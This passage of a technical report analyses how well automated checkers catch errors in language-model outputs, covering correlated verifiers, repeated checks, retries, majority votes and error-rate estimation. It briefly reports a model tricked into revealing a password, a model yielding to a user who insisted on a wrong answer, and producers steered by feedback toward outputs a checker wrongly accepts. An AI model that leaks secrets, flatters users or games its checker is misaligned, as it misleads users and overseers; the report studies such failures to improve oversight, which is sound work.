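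Comparing GPT-5.1's answers with those of another developer's model gave a more robust gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28% of the questions. GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those, compared with 92.6% overall. Treating a difference as a flag gives a catch rate of roughly 72% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 24%. Using these differences to rank answers with the same level of agreement raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800, and some gain remained under execution match. Claude was not given GPT-5.1's answer, so that answer couldn't influence it, but both models could still misread a question in the same way.

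Venkat and Anjali also fitted a logistic regression and tested it on whole databases left out of the fitting, but it did no better than agreement alone on either benchmark. Patterns found on one benchmark didn't always carry over to the other. An empty result seemed a useful warning sign on BIRD, where queries that returned no rows were right less than 7% of the time, but on Spider such queries were right 73% of the time.

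More samples don't help if the model lacks information it needs, as in the earlier case of the unfilled location column. In another case, someone asked how much water was used, and the system reported the weight of stored products that contain water. Venkat and Anjali propose having experts write down definitions, such as which tables record use and which record storage, and checking queries against them. They haven't yet tested whether this catches confident errors without withholding many right answers.

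### Chemistry errors that varied between samples

Errors in chemistry were often less consistent. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for facts such as molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). For rare compounds, the samples scattered over different wrong formulas, though the researchers had expected the models to repeat the same one. Disagreement among eight samples caught 86% of these errors. The results could differ from Tan and colleagues' because a complicated formula can be wrong in many ways, while a trivia question or a database query may have one tempting wrong answer.

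For formation energies, sample disagreement caught 67% of the errors, while a deterministic checker that looks up values in a database caught 31%. The deterministic checker must first identify the value and the substance in the model's prose, which it often failed to do. But disagreement also raised far more false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the study's precision figures, assuming 31% of the values were wrong, as in its baseline run.

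| Formation-energy check | Catch rate | Precision of flags | False-alarm rate, approximate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 31% | 55% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Language-model judge | 53% | 53% | 21% | 1.7 |
| Sample disagreement | 67% | 36% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Disagreement in meaning | 57% | 51% | 25% | 1.7 |

Disagreement caught more than twice as many errors as the lookup, but a pass from it was hardly more informative. The last row counts values with the same meaning as agreeing, which removed many of the false alarms but only some of the catches. For molecular formulas, the lookup caught 92% of errors.

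Where the software could extract a value, using both checks together raised the share of formation-energy errors caught during generation from 19% to about 95%. The final answers didn't become more accurate, though. The combined system also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and because a flag from disagreement doesn't supply the correct value, the models often replaced one wrong number with another.

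The earlier formula for the error rate after repairs, (1 − p)(1 − ρc), assumes that repairs never introduce new errors. Polat and colleagues add a term for the damage from needless repairs. If a share b of the falsely flagged outputs becomes wrong, the final error rate is

(1 − p)(1 − ρc) + pfb

For molecular formulas, the base error rate was 22%, the catch rate c during generation was 82%, and ρ, the share of repairs that succeed, was 97%. Without its small second term, the formula gives an error rate of 4.5% after repair, close to the observed 4%.

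### The checker's own confidence

A checker's verdicts vary in reliability too, and its reasoning can help a team decide which to trust. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a method for checkers that compare claims with a source document. The method measures how many reasoning steps agree with the final verdict, how evenly the evidence is split, and whether quotations appear in the source. A logistic regression combines these measures with simpler features, such as the number of hedging words.

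With GPT-4.1-mini as the checker, VERDI separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 on three public benchmarks. The verdicts' token probabilities were nearly useless for this because almost all were above 0.999. When GPT-5.4-mini ran three factual checks in a company's own system, sending 18% to 23% of its verdicts to people would have caught 71% to 88% of its mistakes.

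Those mistakes include false alarms as well as missed errors, so 71% to 88% isn't the share of missed errors that people would see. VERDI looks for reasoning that conflicts with the verdict or the source. If the checker misreads a question the same way the producer did and then reasons consistently, VERDI may find no conflict.

### Accepting, rejecting or sending to a stronger check

After combining producer confidence with the checker's verdict, a team has a probability P that each output is right. It can accept the output, reject it or send it to a stronger check, such as a human expert. Let K be the cost of the stronger check, A the cost of accepting a wrong output and R the cost of rejecting a right one. On average, accepting costs (1 − P)A and rejecting costs PR. If the stronger check is always correct, the cheapest policy is to

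- accept if P is above 1 − K/A,
- reject if P is below K/R,
- and send everything in between to the stronger check.

If K/R is higher than 1 − K/A, the stronger check is never worth running. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that an optimal policy has this two-threshold form when the weaker check's score is calibrated. The number of stronger checks avoided also depends on how often the score is close to 0 or 1. If a calibrated score were always in the middle, every output would go to the stronger check.

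Suppose an expert check takes one hour, accepting a wrong output loses 40 hours, and rejecting a right one loses four. The team should accept outputs with a probability of being correct above 97.5%, reject those below 25%, and send the rest to the expert. Using the overall catch rate in the first example, the team would estimate that passes in the confident group have a 98.2% chance of being correct, and accept them. The true probability is 96.4%, so the team should have sent them to the expert. Accepting all of the roughly 690 passes would lose about 980 hours to errors, while checking them would take about 690.

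Some systems run more automated checks before involving a person. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) describes one that checks medical diagnoses made by AI agents. The system scores each step against clinical guidelines and converts the scores into a probability with Bayesian logistic regression. If the probability is uncertain, it uses more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with alternatives. Its AUROC was above 0.94 on three diseases. However, a system that runs extra checks only when it is uncertain will scrutinize confident errors the least.

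Kiyani and colleagues address this by randomly sending some confidently accepted and rejected outputs to the stronger check, which gives the team labels for them. In the first example, randomly checking 5% of the confident passes would require about 34 checks per 1,000 outputs and find about one error, so learning the error rate this way takes time.

The algorithm uses the stronger check's results to adjust the thresholds, without assuming the score is calibrated. The team sets a limit on the share of wrong outputs the system accepts unchecked, and another on the share of right outputs it rejects unchecked. When the stronger check finds a wrong output, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the output's score was above it, and lowers the threshold slightly if not. It weights the randomly checked outputs as in importance sampling.

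On small Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 44.2% when the stronger check examined every step and 33.6% when the system used only the weaker score. With both limits set at 1%, the algorithm reached 43.1% with 46% fewer stronger checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weaker score was less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 stronger checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks per problem when every answer received a stronger check.

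The limits hold only on average over all outputs, because the thresholds depend on the cheap score alone. The checker in the first example misses 34% of errors overall, so it would meet a limit of 35% while missing 70% of the errors in the confident group. A team could guard against confident errors by setting a separate limit for each band of producer confidence, but it would need enough random checks in the confident band to tell whether the system meets that band's limit.

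## Repeated checks and repeated attempts

If one pass isn't enough evidence to accept an output, a team can run the checker again. If the verdicts were independent, each pass would multiply the odds that the output is right by the same likelihood ratio. With c at 70% and f at 10%, each pass would triple the odds, so three passes would raise the probability that an output is right from 90% to 99.6%.

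Later passes are usually worth less than this, because the errors that survive the first check are mostly ones that the checker tends to miss. If half of 100 wrong outputs have easy errors, which the checker catches 95% of the time, and half have hard errors, which it catches 45% of the time, then c is 70%. On average, the first check leaves 2.5 of the easy errors and 27.5 of the hard ones. When the same checker reads those 30 outputs again, it catches an average of 14.75, or only 49%.

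Systems that check mathematical proofs already use repeated checks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if all k runs of its checker accept it. Extra runs can only add rejections, so they catch more wrong proofs but also reject more correct ones. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) varies the checks. Its most efficient version reads the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces, and rejects the proof as soon as any reading finds an error.

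### A catch rate that varies from error to error

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, from July 2026, works out how reliability grows when each error has its own probability u of being missed. Such an error passes k checks with probability uᵏ. If the checker never flags right outputs,

odds after k passes = p/(1 − p) ÷ (average of uᵏ over all errors)

The checks are independent only if u is 1 − c for every error, in which case the average is (1 − c)ᵏ. If u varies, the average is higher for every k above 1, because errors with a high u make up a growing share of the errors left after each check.

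The paper's main example assumes that u follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The curve then depends only on c and on ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output. Among errors that have already passed j checks, the share that the next check misses is

[(1 − c)(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [(1 − ρ) + jρ]

When c is 70% and ρ is 0.3, the first check misses 30% of errors. The second check misses 51% of the errors that remain at that point, the fifth misses 74% and the tenth misses 86%. The table shows how this affects an output that starts with a 50% chance of being right.

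| Passes | Errors left per 1,000, if independent | Errors left per 1,000, with ρ = 0.3 | Reliability, if independent | Reliability, with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

A team that assumed independence would expect an error rate of about 0.2% after five passes, but the true rate is 4.7%. The assumption causes no error for a single check, so a team could test its one-check formula carefully, find that it works, and still be wrong by a factor of 20 when it extends the formula to five checks.

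### Blind spots and false alarms

In that example, enough checks would eventually catch every error. If the checker has a blind spot, they won't. When the checker never catches a share B of the errors, no number of passes can multiply the odds by more than 1/B, and reliability can't rise above

p / [p + (1 − p)B]

If a verifier has a blind spot of 10%, meaning it misses 10% of errors no matter how many times it checks, repeated checks can raise confidence that an output is correct from 50% to at most 91%, or from 90% to at most 98.9%.

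False alarms can make extra checks harmful. A second example in the paper has the same wrong outputs, but the checker passes right outputs only 67% of the time on average, and some pass more easily than others. Reliability rises from 69% after one pass to a peak of 78.7% after five, then falls to 62% after 20. About 1% of the right outputs pass all 20 checks, compared with 0.6% of the wrong ones.

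Another check helps only if, among the outputs that have passed so far, it passes right ones more often than wrong ones. In the example, the sixth check would pass 76% of the remaining right outputs and 78% of the remaining wrong ones, so it would not help. This checker's average likelihood ratio for a pass, 2.2, describes only the first check and can't be used to judge later ones.

A false-alarm rate of 33% is high. If each run of the checker instead had an independent 10% chance of flagging any given right output, checks would keep helping until the fourteenth, but the first five would already have discarded 41% of the right outputs.

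### Measuring the correlation

To estimate ρ, a team collects the producer's own wrong outputs and runs the checker on each at least twice, with some randomness in its sampling. Planted errors or another model's errors would give the wrong correlation. If m₁ is the share of verdicts that are passes and m₂ is the share of outputs that passed both times,

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ − m₁²)

For example, of 100 wrong outputs checked twice, 18 pass both checks, 24 pass only one and 58 pass neither. So m₁ is 0.30, m₂ is 0.18 and ρ is 0.43, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.62. A wrong output that passes the first check passes the second 60% of the time (0.18/0.30), so the second check catches 40% of what the first one missed.

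Predicting what happens after five or ten checks is much harder. All three checkers below have a catch rate of 70% and a correlation of about 0.3, so you can't tell them apart from two verdicts on each output. The outputs again have a 50% chance of being right before any checks.

| How the errors differ | After 2 passes | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half caught 95% of the time, half 45% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
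| Beta distribution | 86.7% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| 11% never caught, the rest 79% of the time | 86.7% | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Finding a checker's blind spot takes many verdicts on each output. The paper simulates one checker that always misses a particular 10% of errors and another that catches those same errors 3% of the time. Their results look nearly the same with five verdicts per error and differ clearly with 50. A team that plans to rely on k checks should therefore run all k on its known wrong outputs and count how many pass every check. With only a few dozen wrong outputs, it can't rule out a blind spot covering several per cent of errors.

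All of the paper's own tests use simulated verdicts, and it does not yet report measurements of a real producer and checker. With 4,000 simulated errors and a true ρ of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.27. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five passes, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the same beta distribution that the fitted curve assumes, so these results support the estimation method but are weak evidence about real checkers.

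If ρ turns out to be high, the paper recommends changing the checker or giving it different evidence instead of adding runs. Real measurements suggest that one better check can be worth several weak ones. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had OpenAI models check a small Qwen model's answers to hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of the wrong answers, so one of its passes multiplies the odds by at most 2.4, and three independent passes by at most 13.5. GPT-4.1 missed about 5%. It rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 15% and a likelihood ratio of about 17 for a single pass. That ratio is uncertain, because the interval for the 5% runs from 2% to 12%. (Rajput and colleagues call the average miss rate the "blind-spot rate", which is different from the share of errors that a checker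 never catches.)

### How correlated real checkers are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as right. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

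The paper converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from item to item. For k judges with an average correlation of r, it is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For the nine judges, this gives 2.2. With r at 0.39, adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

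Using judges from several developers helped only slightly. The correlation averaged 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same one, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46. The nine judges again had about two effective votes on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses.

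Some of this correlation probably comes from ambiguous sentences, where the most common human label is hardly more correct than another. But the judges still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. A bigger problem is that the judges were classifying sentences, not checking another model's work, and the 0.39 covers all their mistakes. A team shouldn't use it as the value of ρ, which concerns only misses on the producer's wrong outputs.

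*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the effective-votes measure can overlook a checker that is useful only in a small, identifiable set of cases. It describes a system that runs a symbolic verifier only when five models split three to two. Such a verifier might correct many of the split decisions while barely changing the average correlation.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports data closer to the problem of checking a producer. Eight language-model judges read 11,015 wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B had given to competition mathematics problems. The judges accepted 51% of these answers on average, and a third were accepted by at least six judges. If the verdicts had been independent and every answer equally convincing, that share would have been about 15%.

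### Taking a majority vote

Teams that worry about false alarms often accept an output when most of the checks pass it. A majority vote makes the checker's usual verdict on each output more likely to be the final one, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the checker misses an error 75% of the time, a majority of nine checks will miss it about 95% of the time.

According to Iyengar, taking the majority of k calls on a given task lowers the reliability of accepted answers exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

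On the mathematics problems, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers (a factor of 1.03). When reliability is calculated task by task, the extra calls made accepted answers less reliable on 61% of tasks but left the average at about 72%.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7%. The average reliability of accepted answers rose from 57% to 64%. A forecast that applied the same two acceptance rates to every question overstated the benefit about twofold, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. The models are old, but the contrast is a good reason for a team to test majority voting on its own labelled outputs before paying for it.

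### Retrying until something passes

When the checker flags an output, the producer can often try again. But tasks differ in difficulty, and retrying gives the producer more chances to return a wrong answer on the hard ones, so the single-check formula no longer gives the right error rate.

Suppose tasks come in two equally common kinds, easy and hard. The producer is right on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. The checker's catch rate c is 70%, and it never flags a right output.

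On a first attempt, 93% of outputs on easy tasks pass (90% right and 3% wrong), and 37% of outputs on hard tasks pass (10% right and 27% wrong). Of all first attempts that pass, 77% are right. If the producer retries every task until something passes, every hard task returns an answer. Only 27% of those answers are right, compared with 97% on easy tasks, so the average across both falls to 62%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right answer | Tasks with a wrong answer | Tasks with no answer | Right among answers |
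|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 66.9% |
| No limit | 61.9% | 38.1% | 0% | 61.9% |

The catch rate is 70% in every row. If a team measured the reliability of first attempts and then switched on unlimited retries, it would expect 23% of its answers to be wrong, but 38% would be wrong.

Going from one attempt to unlimited attempts adds about 12 right answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. It may be fine for a puzzle benchmark, where a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, but it would not be worthwhile for code that goes straight into use.

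The number of attempts an output took to pass is evidence of whether it is right. In the example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is right 77% of the time, compared with 42% for the second attempt and 29% for the third. A team can therefore recover much of the lost reliability by recording the attempt number and accepting late passes only after a stronger check.

Iyengar derives a general formula for a single task. In this report's notation, let a = p(1 − f) be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c) the chance that it passes at all. The probability of ending up with a right answer after up to N attempts is

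(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The first factor, a/s, is the probability that a passed output is right, and it doesn't depend on N, the number of attempts. The second factor is the probability that at least one attempt passes, which approaches one as N grows. For the two kinds of task in the example, a/s is 97% and 27%, which average to the 62% in the last row of the table. The formula assumes that attempts on a given task are independent, so it doesn't cover a producer that repeats the same wrong answer.

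Differences in difficulty can be as large as in the example. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's attempts were right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Most retries will go to problems like these, and unless the checker is very good, most of the answers it accepts for them will be wrong.

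The verifier's errors can cluster by task too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined eight attempts by a small Qwen model at each prompt and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors on them. The eight attempts carried about as much information on those errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was highest for answers that the verifier had to parse, such as fractions, roots and intervals, and close to zero for simple formatting differences. A verifier that misreads a fraction on one attempt will probably misread it on the next. A team measuring c and f should therefore sample many tasks rather than many attempts at a few.

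Under Iyengar's formula, false alarms reduce reliability even when the producer can retry, because a higher f lowers a/s. This contradicts *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, which suggests that false alarms only add attempts in that case. In the example with 20 checks, an output that passed all of them was right 62% of the time, and the same would be true of an output that passed only after many retries.

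It would also take many attempts and checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected numbers per accepted output as 1/s attempts and t/s checks, where t is the number of checks per attempt and s is now the chance that an attempt passes all of them. For the 20-check example, that comes to about 119 attempts and 2,400 checks. Stopping at the first flag would avoid many of the checks but wouldn't reduce the number of attempts.

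### Choosing the number of checks and the threshold

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol combine repeated checks with retries. Their system has n checkers vote on each output and returns it if at least k approve. Otherwise, the producer tries again. They estimate the error rate and cost for many pairs of n and k, then choose the cheapest pair that meets a target error rate.

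They estimate the error rate in two ways. The simpler estimate uses one average approval rate for good outputs and another for bad ones, so it assumes the checks are independent. The other measures a separate approval rate for each sampled output, using 50 checks per output, so it accounts for bad outputs that are unusually convincing.

The method was tested on two prompts with old models. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a user tried to trick GPT-3.5 into revealing a password, which worked in 11 of 50 trials. Each test used six checkers and ran until the system had returned 1,000 outputs.

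| | Wrong without checks | Predicted, average approval rates | Predicted, separate approval rates | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 22% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their formula reproduces the first column of predictions only with a threshold of three. Both estimates were reasonably close. In the password test, the estimate that assumes independence fell just below the 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. An underestimate would be expected if convincing errors survive repeated checks.

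Their extrapolations are much less convincing. Using separate approval rates, they calculate that the password system could reach an error rate of one in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. This requires every bad output to be less likely to be approved than the best good ones. They saw only 11 bad outputs. Even if 24% of bad outputs were of a kind that every checker approves, a sample of 11 would have a 5% chance of containing none of that kind. Each test also used a single prompt, so the results don't include the extra errors that come from retrying hard tasks.

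### When the producer sees the verdicts

Many systems give the producer feedback on why an attempt failed. This feedback can help the producer fix the error, but it can also steer the producer towards outputs that the checker wrongly accepts, so a catch rate measured on first attempts may overstate the catch rate on later ones.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, propose a rule for when to accept an output. The rule is valid however the producer reacts to feedback, but it needs complete past runs with a reference label for every attempt. For each new attempt, it compares the checker's recent scores with those from past runs whose attempt at the same stage was wrong. The result is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the attempt is wrong.

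The team sets a limit α on the chance of accepting a wrong output and divides it among the attempts. If attempt t gets a share γ of the limit, the rule accepts that attempt when its e-value is at least 1/(αγ). With a limit of 5% spread evenly over ten attempts, the e-value has to reach 200. An e-value can't exceed the number of past wrong attempts at that stage plus one, so the team would need at least 199 past wrong attempts at that stage. Hegazy and colleagues therefore also use the labelled runs to find a lower threshold that still keeps the average error within the limit. They tested the method on simulated data and on protein design, using a structure predictor that needs little compute as the checker and AlphaFold 3 for the reference labels.

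The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past ones, so a new producer needs a new set of labelled runs. A run that returns nothing also counts as a run without an error. If the limit is 5% and only half of the runs return an output, up to 10% of the returned outputs could be wrong.

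## Estimating the error rate of a batch or a long document

A team may care more about how many errors a batch contains than about any single output. It may want the error rate of everything the producer wrote, to judge the producer, or the error rate of the outputs that passed, to know what reaches users. In the 10,000-output example, about 6.6% of all outputs and 2% of the passed ones were wrong.

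A team can estimate the error rate among passed outputs by labelling a random sample of them, without knowing the catch rate. It needs the catch rate when it wants to apply what it learned from one batch to another with a different base error rate, without labelling again.

### From the flag rate to the error rate

Suppose a share E of the outputs in a batch is wrong. The checker flags a share c of those and a share f of the rest, so the share of the batch that it flags is

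r = cE + f(1 − E)

The team can observe r without any labels. Solving for E gives

E = (r − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

In the example, r was 0.08, c was 0.723 and f was 0.0343, so E is 0.0457 / 0.689, or 6.6%. The team already had this number from the labels it used to estimate c and f, but the formula is useful for the next batch. If the checker flags 12% of next month's outputs, and c and f haven't changed, 12.4% of all outputs in that batch are wrong. The error rate among the outputs that pass is E(1 − c) / (1 − r), or 3.9%, about twice the rate in the first batch.

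The flag rate by itself is a poor estimate of the error rate. For this checker, the two match only when 11% of outputs are wrong. The flag rate overestimates the error rate when fewer outputs are wrong, because false alarms then outnumber missed errors, and underestimates it when more are wrong.

When the producer gets worse, a larger share of both flagged and passed items is wrong. In the labelled sample, 60% of flagged items and 2% of passed items were wrong, and applying these shares to the new batch gives an error rate of 9.0%, which is too low. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem by fixing a batch's true accuracy at 50% and varying the labelled set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

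A higher false-alarm rate can also raise the flag rate. If the producer hadn't changed but the false-alarm rate had risen from 3.4% to 7.7%, the checker would still have flagged 12%. Hosted models can drift like this, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on *HALLMARK*. Labelling about 50 flags would usually show which had happened, because about 75% of them would be real errors if the producer had got worse, and about 40% if the false-alarm rate had risen.

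### When the flags carry little information

Dividing by c − f magnifies any mistake in the flag rate. In the example, a mistake of one percentage point changes the estimated error rate by about 1.5 points. For the text-to-SQL scoring system that Venkat and Anjali tested, c was only eight points above f, so the same mistake would change the estimate by 12.5 points. Even if a team knew c and f exactly, chance variation in the flag rate over 1,515 answers would give a 95% interval of about 31 points either side of the true error rate of 27%. If c equals f, the formula divides by zero and can't give an estimate, because the checker flags the same share of every batch regardless of its error rate.

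If the checker flags nothing, the formula gives −f / (c − f), which is about −5% in the example. Lee and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, but that zero shouldn't reassure anyone. With f at 3.4%, the checker should flag about 34 of 1,000 outputs even if all of them are correct. If it flags none, either f has changed or something is broken.

A checker that never raises false alarms is more likely to flag nothing. If such a checker flags none of 1,000 outputs, the rule of three puts its true flag rate probably below 0.3%, so the error rate is probably below 0.3% divided by the catch rate, c. That limit is 0.4% if c is 0.72 and 3% if c is 0.1. If c is zero, there is no limit. Zhang and colleagues' gate may have had a catch rate close to zero, since it caught none of 23 known defects.

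### Uncertainty in c and f

Suppose that in an earlier audit the checker flagged 36 of 50 wrong outputs and 17 of 500 right ones, so c is 0.72 and f is 0.034. If the checker then flags 800 of 10,000 new outputs, the correction gives an error rate of 6.7%.

If the team treats c and f as exact, the 95% interval is 5.9% to 7.5%. This is too narrow, because 50 wrong outputs can't determine c very precisely. The approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use has a term for each source of uncertainty. In the notation used here it is

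[r(1 − r)/n + E²c(1 − c)/m₀ + (1 − E)²f(1 − f)/m₁] / (c − f)²

where n is the size of the new batch, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the audit. Their interval also makes small adjustments to the counts, such as adding one caught and one missed error, which help when samples are small. For this batch it runs from 4.0% to 9.4%.

In their simulations with c at 0.7 and f at 0.1, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

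In the example, about 69% of the variance comes from f and only 22% from c. Most outputs are right, so a small error in f changes the expected number of flags a lot. A team that wants to estimate the error rate of a whole batch should therefore label plenty of right outputs. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between right and wrong outputs, based on a pilot of about ten of each. In the example, the split would be roughly one wrong output for every four right ones.

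For a single passed output, the uncertainty in c matters much more. If the producer's confidence is 90% and f is 0.034, the error rate after a pass is 4.7% when c is 0.57 and 1.6% when c is 0.86, the two ends of the range from the earlier labelled sample. Moving f between 0.02 and 0.05 changes the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A threefold range can easily change a decision. If the team accepts only outputs that are at least 97.5% likely to be right, as in the earlier example with an expert check, it can't tell whether this one qualifies. The uncertainty doesn't average out over many outputs, because they all depend on the same c. Of 1,000 such passes, the expected number of wrong ones could be anywhere from 16 to 47.

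### Prediction-powered inference

If the team can label a random sample of the new batch, it can use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which corrects the flag rate without estimating c or f. The team subtracts the sample's error rate from its flag rate, then subtracts the difference from the flag rate for the whole batch. Suppose the checker flags 8% of the batch. In a random sample of 600 outputs, it flags 45 (7.5%), and labellers find that 40 of the 600 (6.7%) are wrong. The flag rate in the sample is 0.8 points too high, so the team estimates that 7.2% of the batch is wrong.

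The batch has a slightly higher flag rate than the sample, and PPI treats each extra flag as one extra error. But many flags are false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ scales the adjustment:

E = (error rate in the sample) + λ × (flag rate in the batch − flag rate in the sample)

For a large batch, the best λ is the share of flagged items that are wrong minus the share of passed items that are wrong. With the rates from the original example, λ is 60% − 2%, or 0.58, and PPI++ gives an estimated error rate of 7.0%.

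*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for batches where the labelled outputs are a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be, and is equivalent to scaling up the labelled flags and passes separately, as the team in the 10,000-output example did.

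Their variance formulas give the following results for 600 random labels from a very large batch with the rates in that example.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points | Equivalent number of labels without a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.02 | 600 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 400 |
| PPI | 0.91 | 740 |
| PPI++ | 0.79 | 1,000 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than using the labels without the checker. It uses the labels only to estimate c and f, and leaves out the direct evidence that 40 of 600 random outputs were wrong. It has to leave that evidence out to work on a batch with a different error rate, so it suits a new batch without labels. PPI++ suits a batch that the team has sampled. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the base error rate to future work.

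They also tested the methods on human votes comparing answers from Claude Opus 4 with answers from three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they gave the methods a tenth of them. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for a number between 0 and 1.

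The judges seem to have contributed little, as expected from their low J (c − f), which was only between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes without any judge would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than with PPI++. The main advantage of PPI++ in this test was that a weak judge didn't spoil the estimate.

### How many labels a checker can save

The benefit of PPI++ depends on R², the squared correlation between the checker's verdicts and the true labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method based only on verdicts and labels can make n labels worth more than n / (1 − R²) labels, however many outputs the checker reads. In the example, R² is 0.40, so 600 labels can be worth at most 1,000.

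Their main result is that R² is at most one half when the checker agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the producer is right. In that case, the checker can at best halve the number of labels needed. This is a serious limit when testing a new model that may be better than every available judge.

The checker in the example falls slightly outside this case because it is wrong less often than the producer (5.0% of the time versus 6.6%). Dorner and colleagues show that the limit becomes 2/ε for a checker that makes ε times as many mistakes as the producer. In the example, the labels could therefore count as up to 2.6 times as many, but they actually count as only 1.7 times as many.

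The savings in the paper's experiments were also below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, none of the three judges made the labels worth twice their number, except when judging the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On a chatbot benchmark, the gain from using GPT-4 as judge was below a factor of two for all six models. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any checker that meets its conditions. It allows larger savings when checking is much easier than doing the task, as with a completed Sudoku.

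A checker that often agrees with the true labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the error rate. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a checker that flags a random 5% agrees with the true labels 90.5% of the time, but using its verdicts doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan studies. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge and R² is 0.7, 65 are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items. Unlimited judge ratings would reduce that number only to 60. At R² = 0.1, extra judge ratings barely help. In a study that would need 100 human ratings without a judge, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

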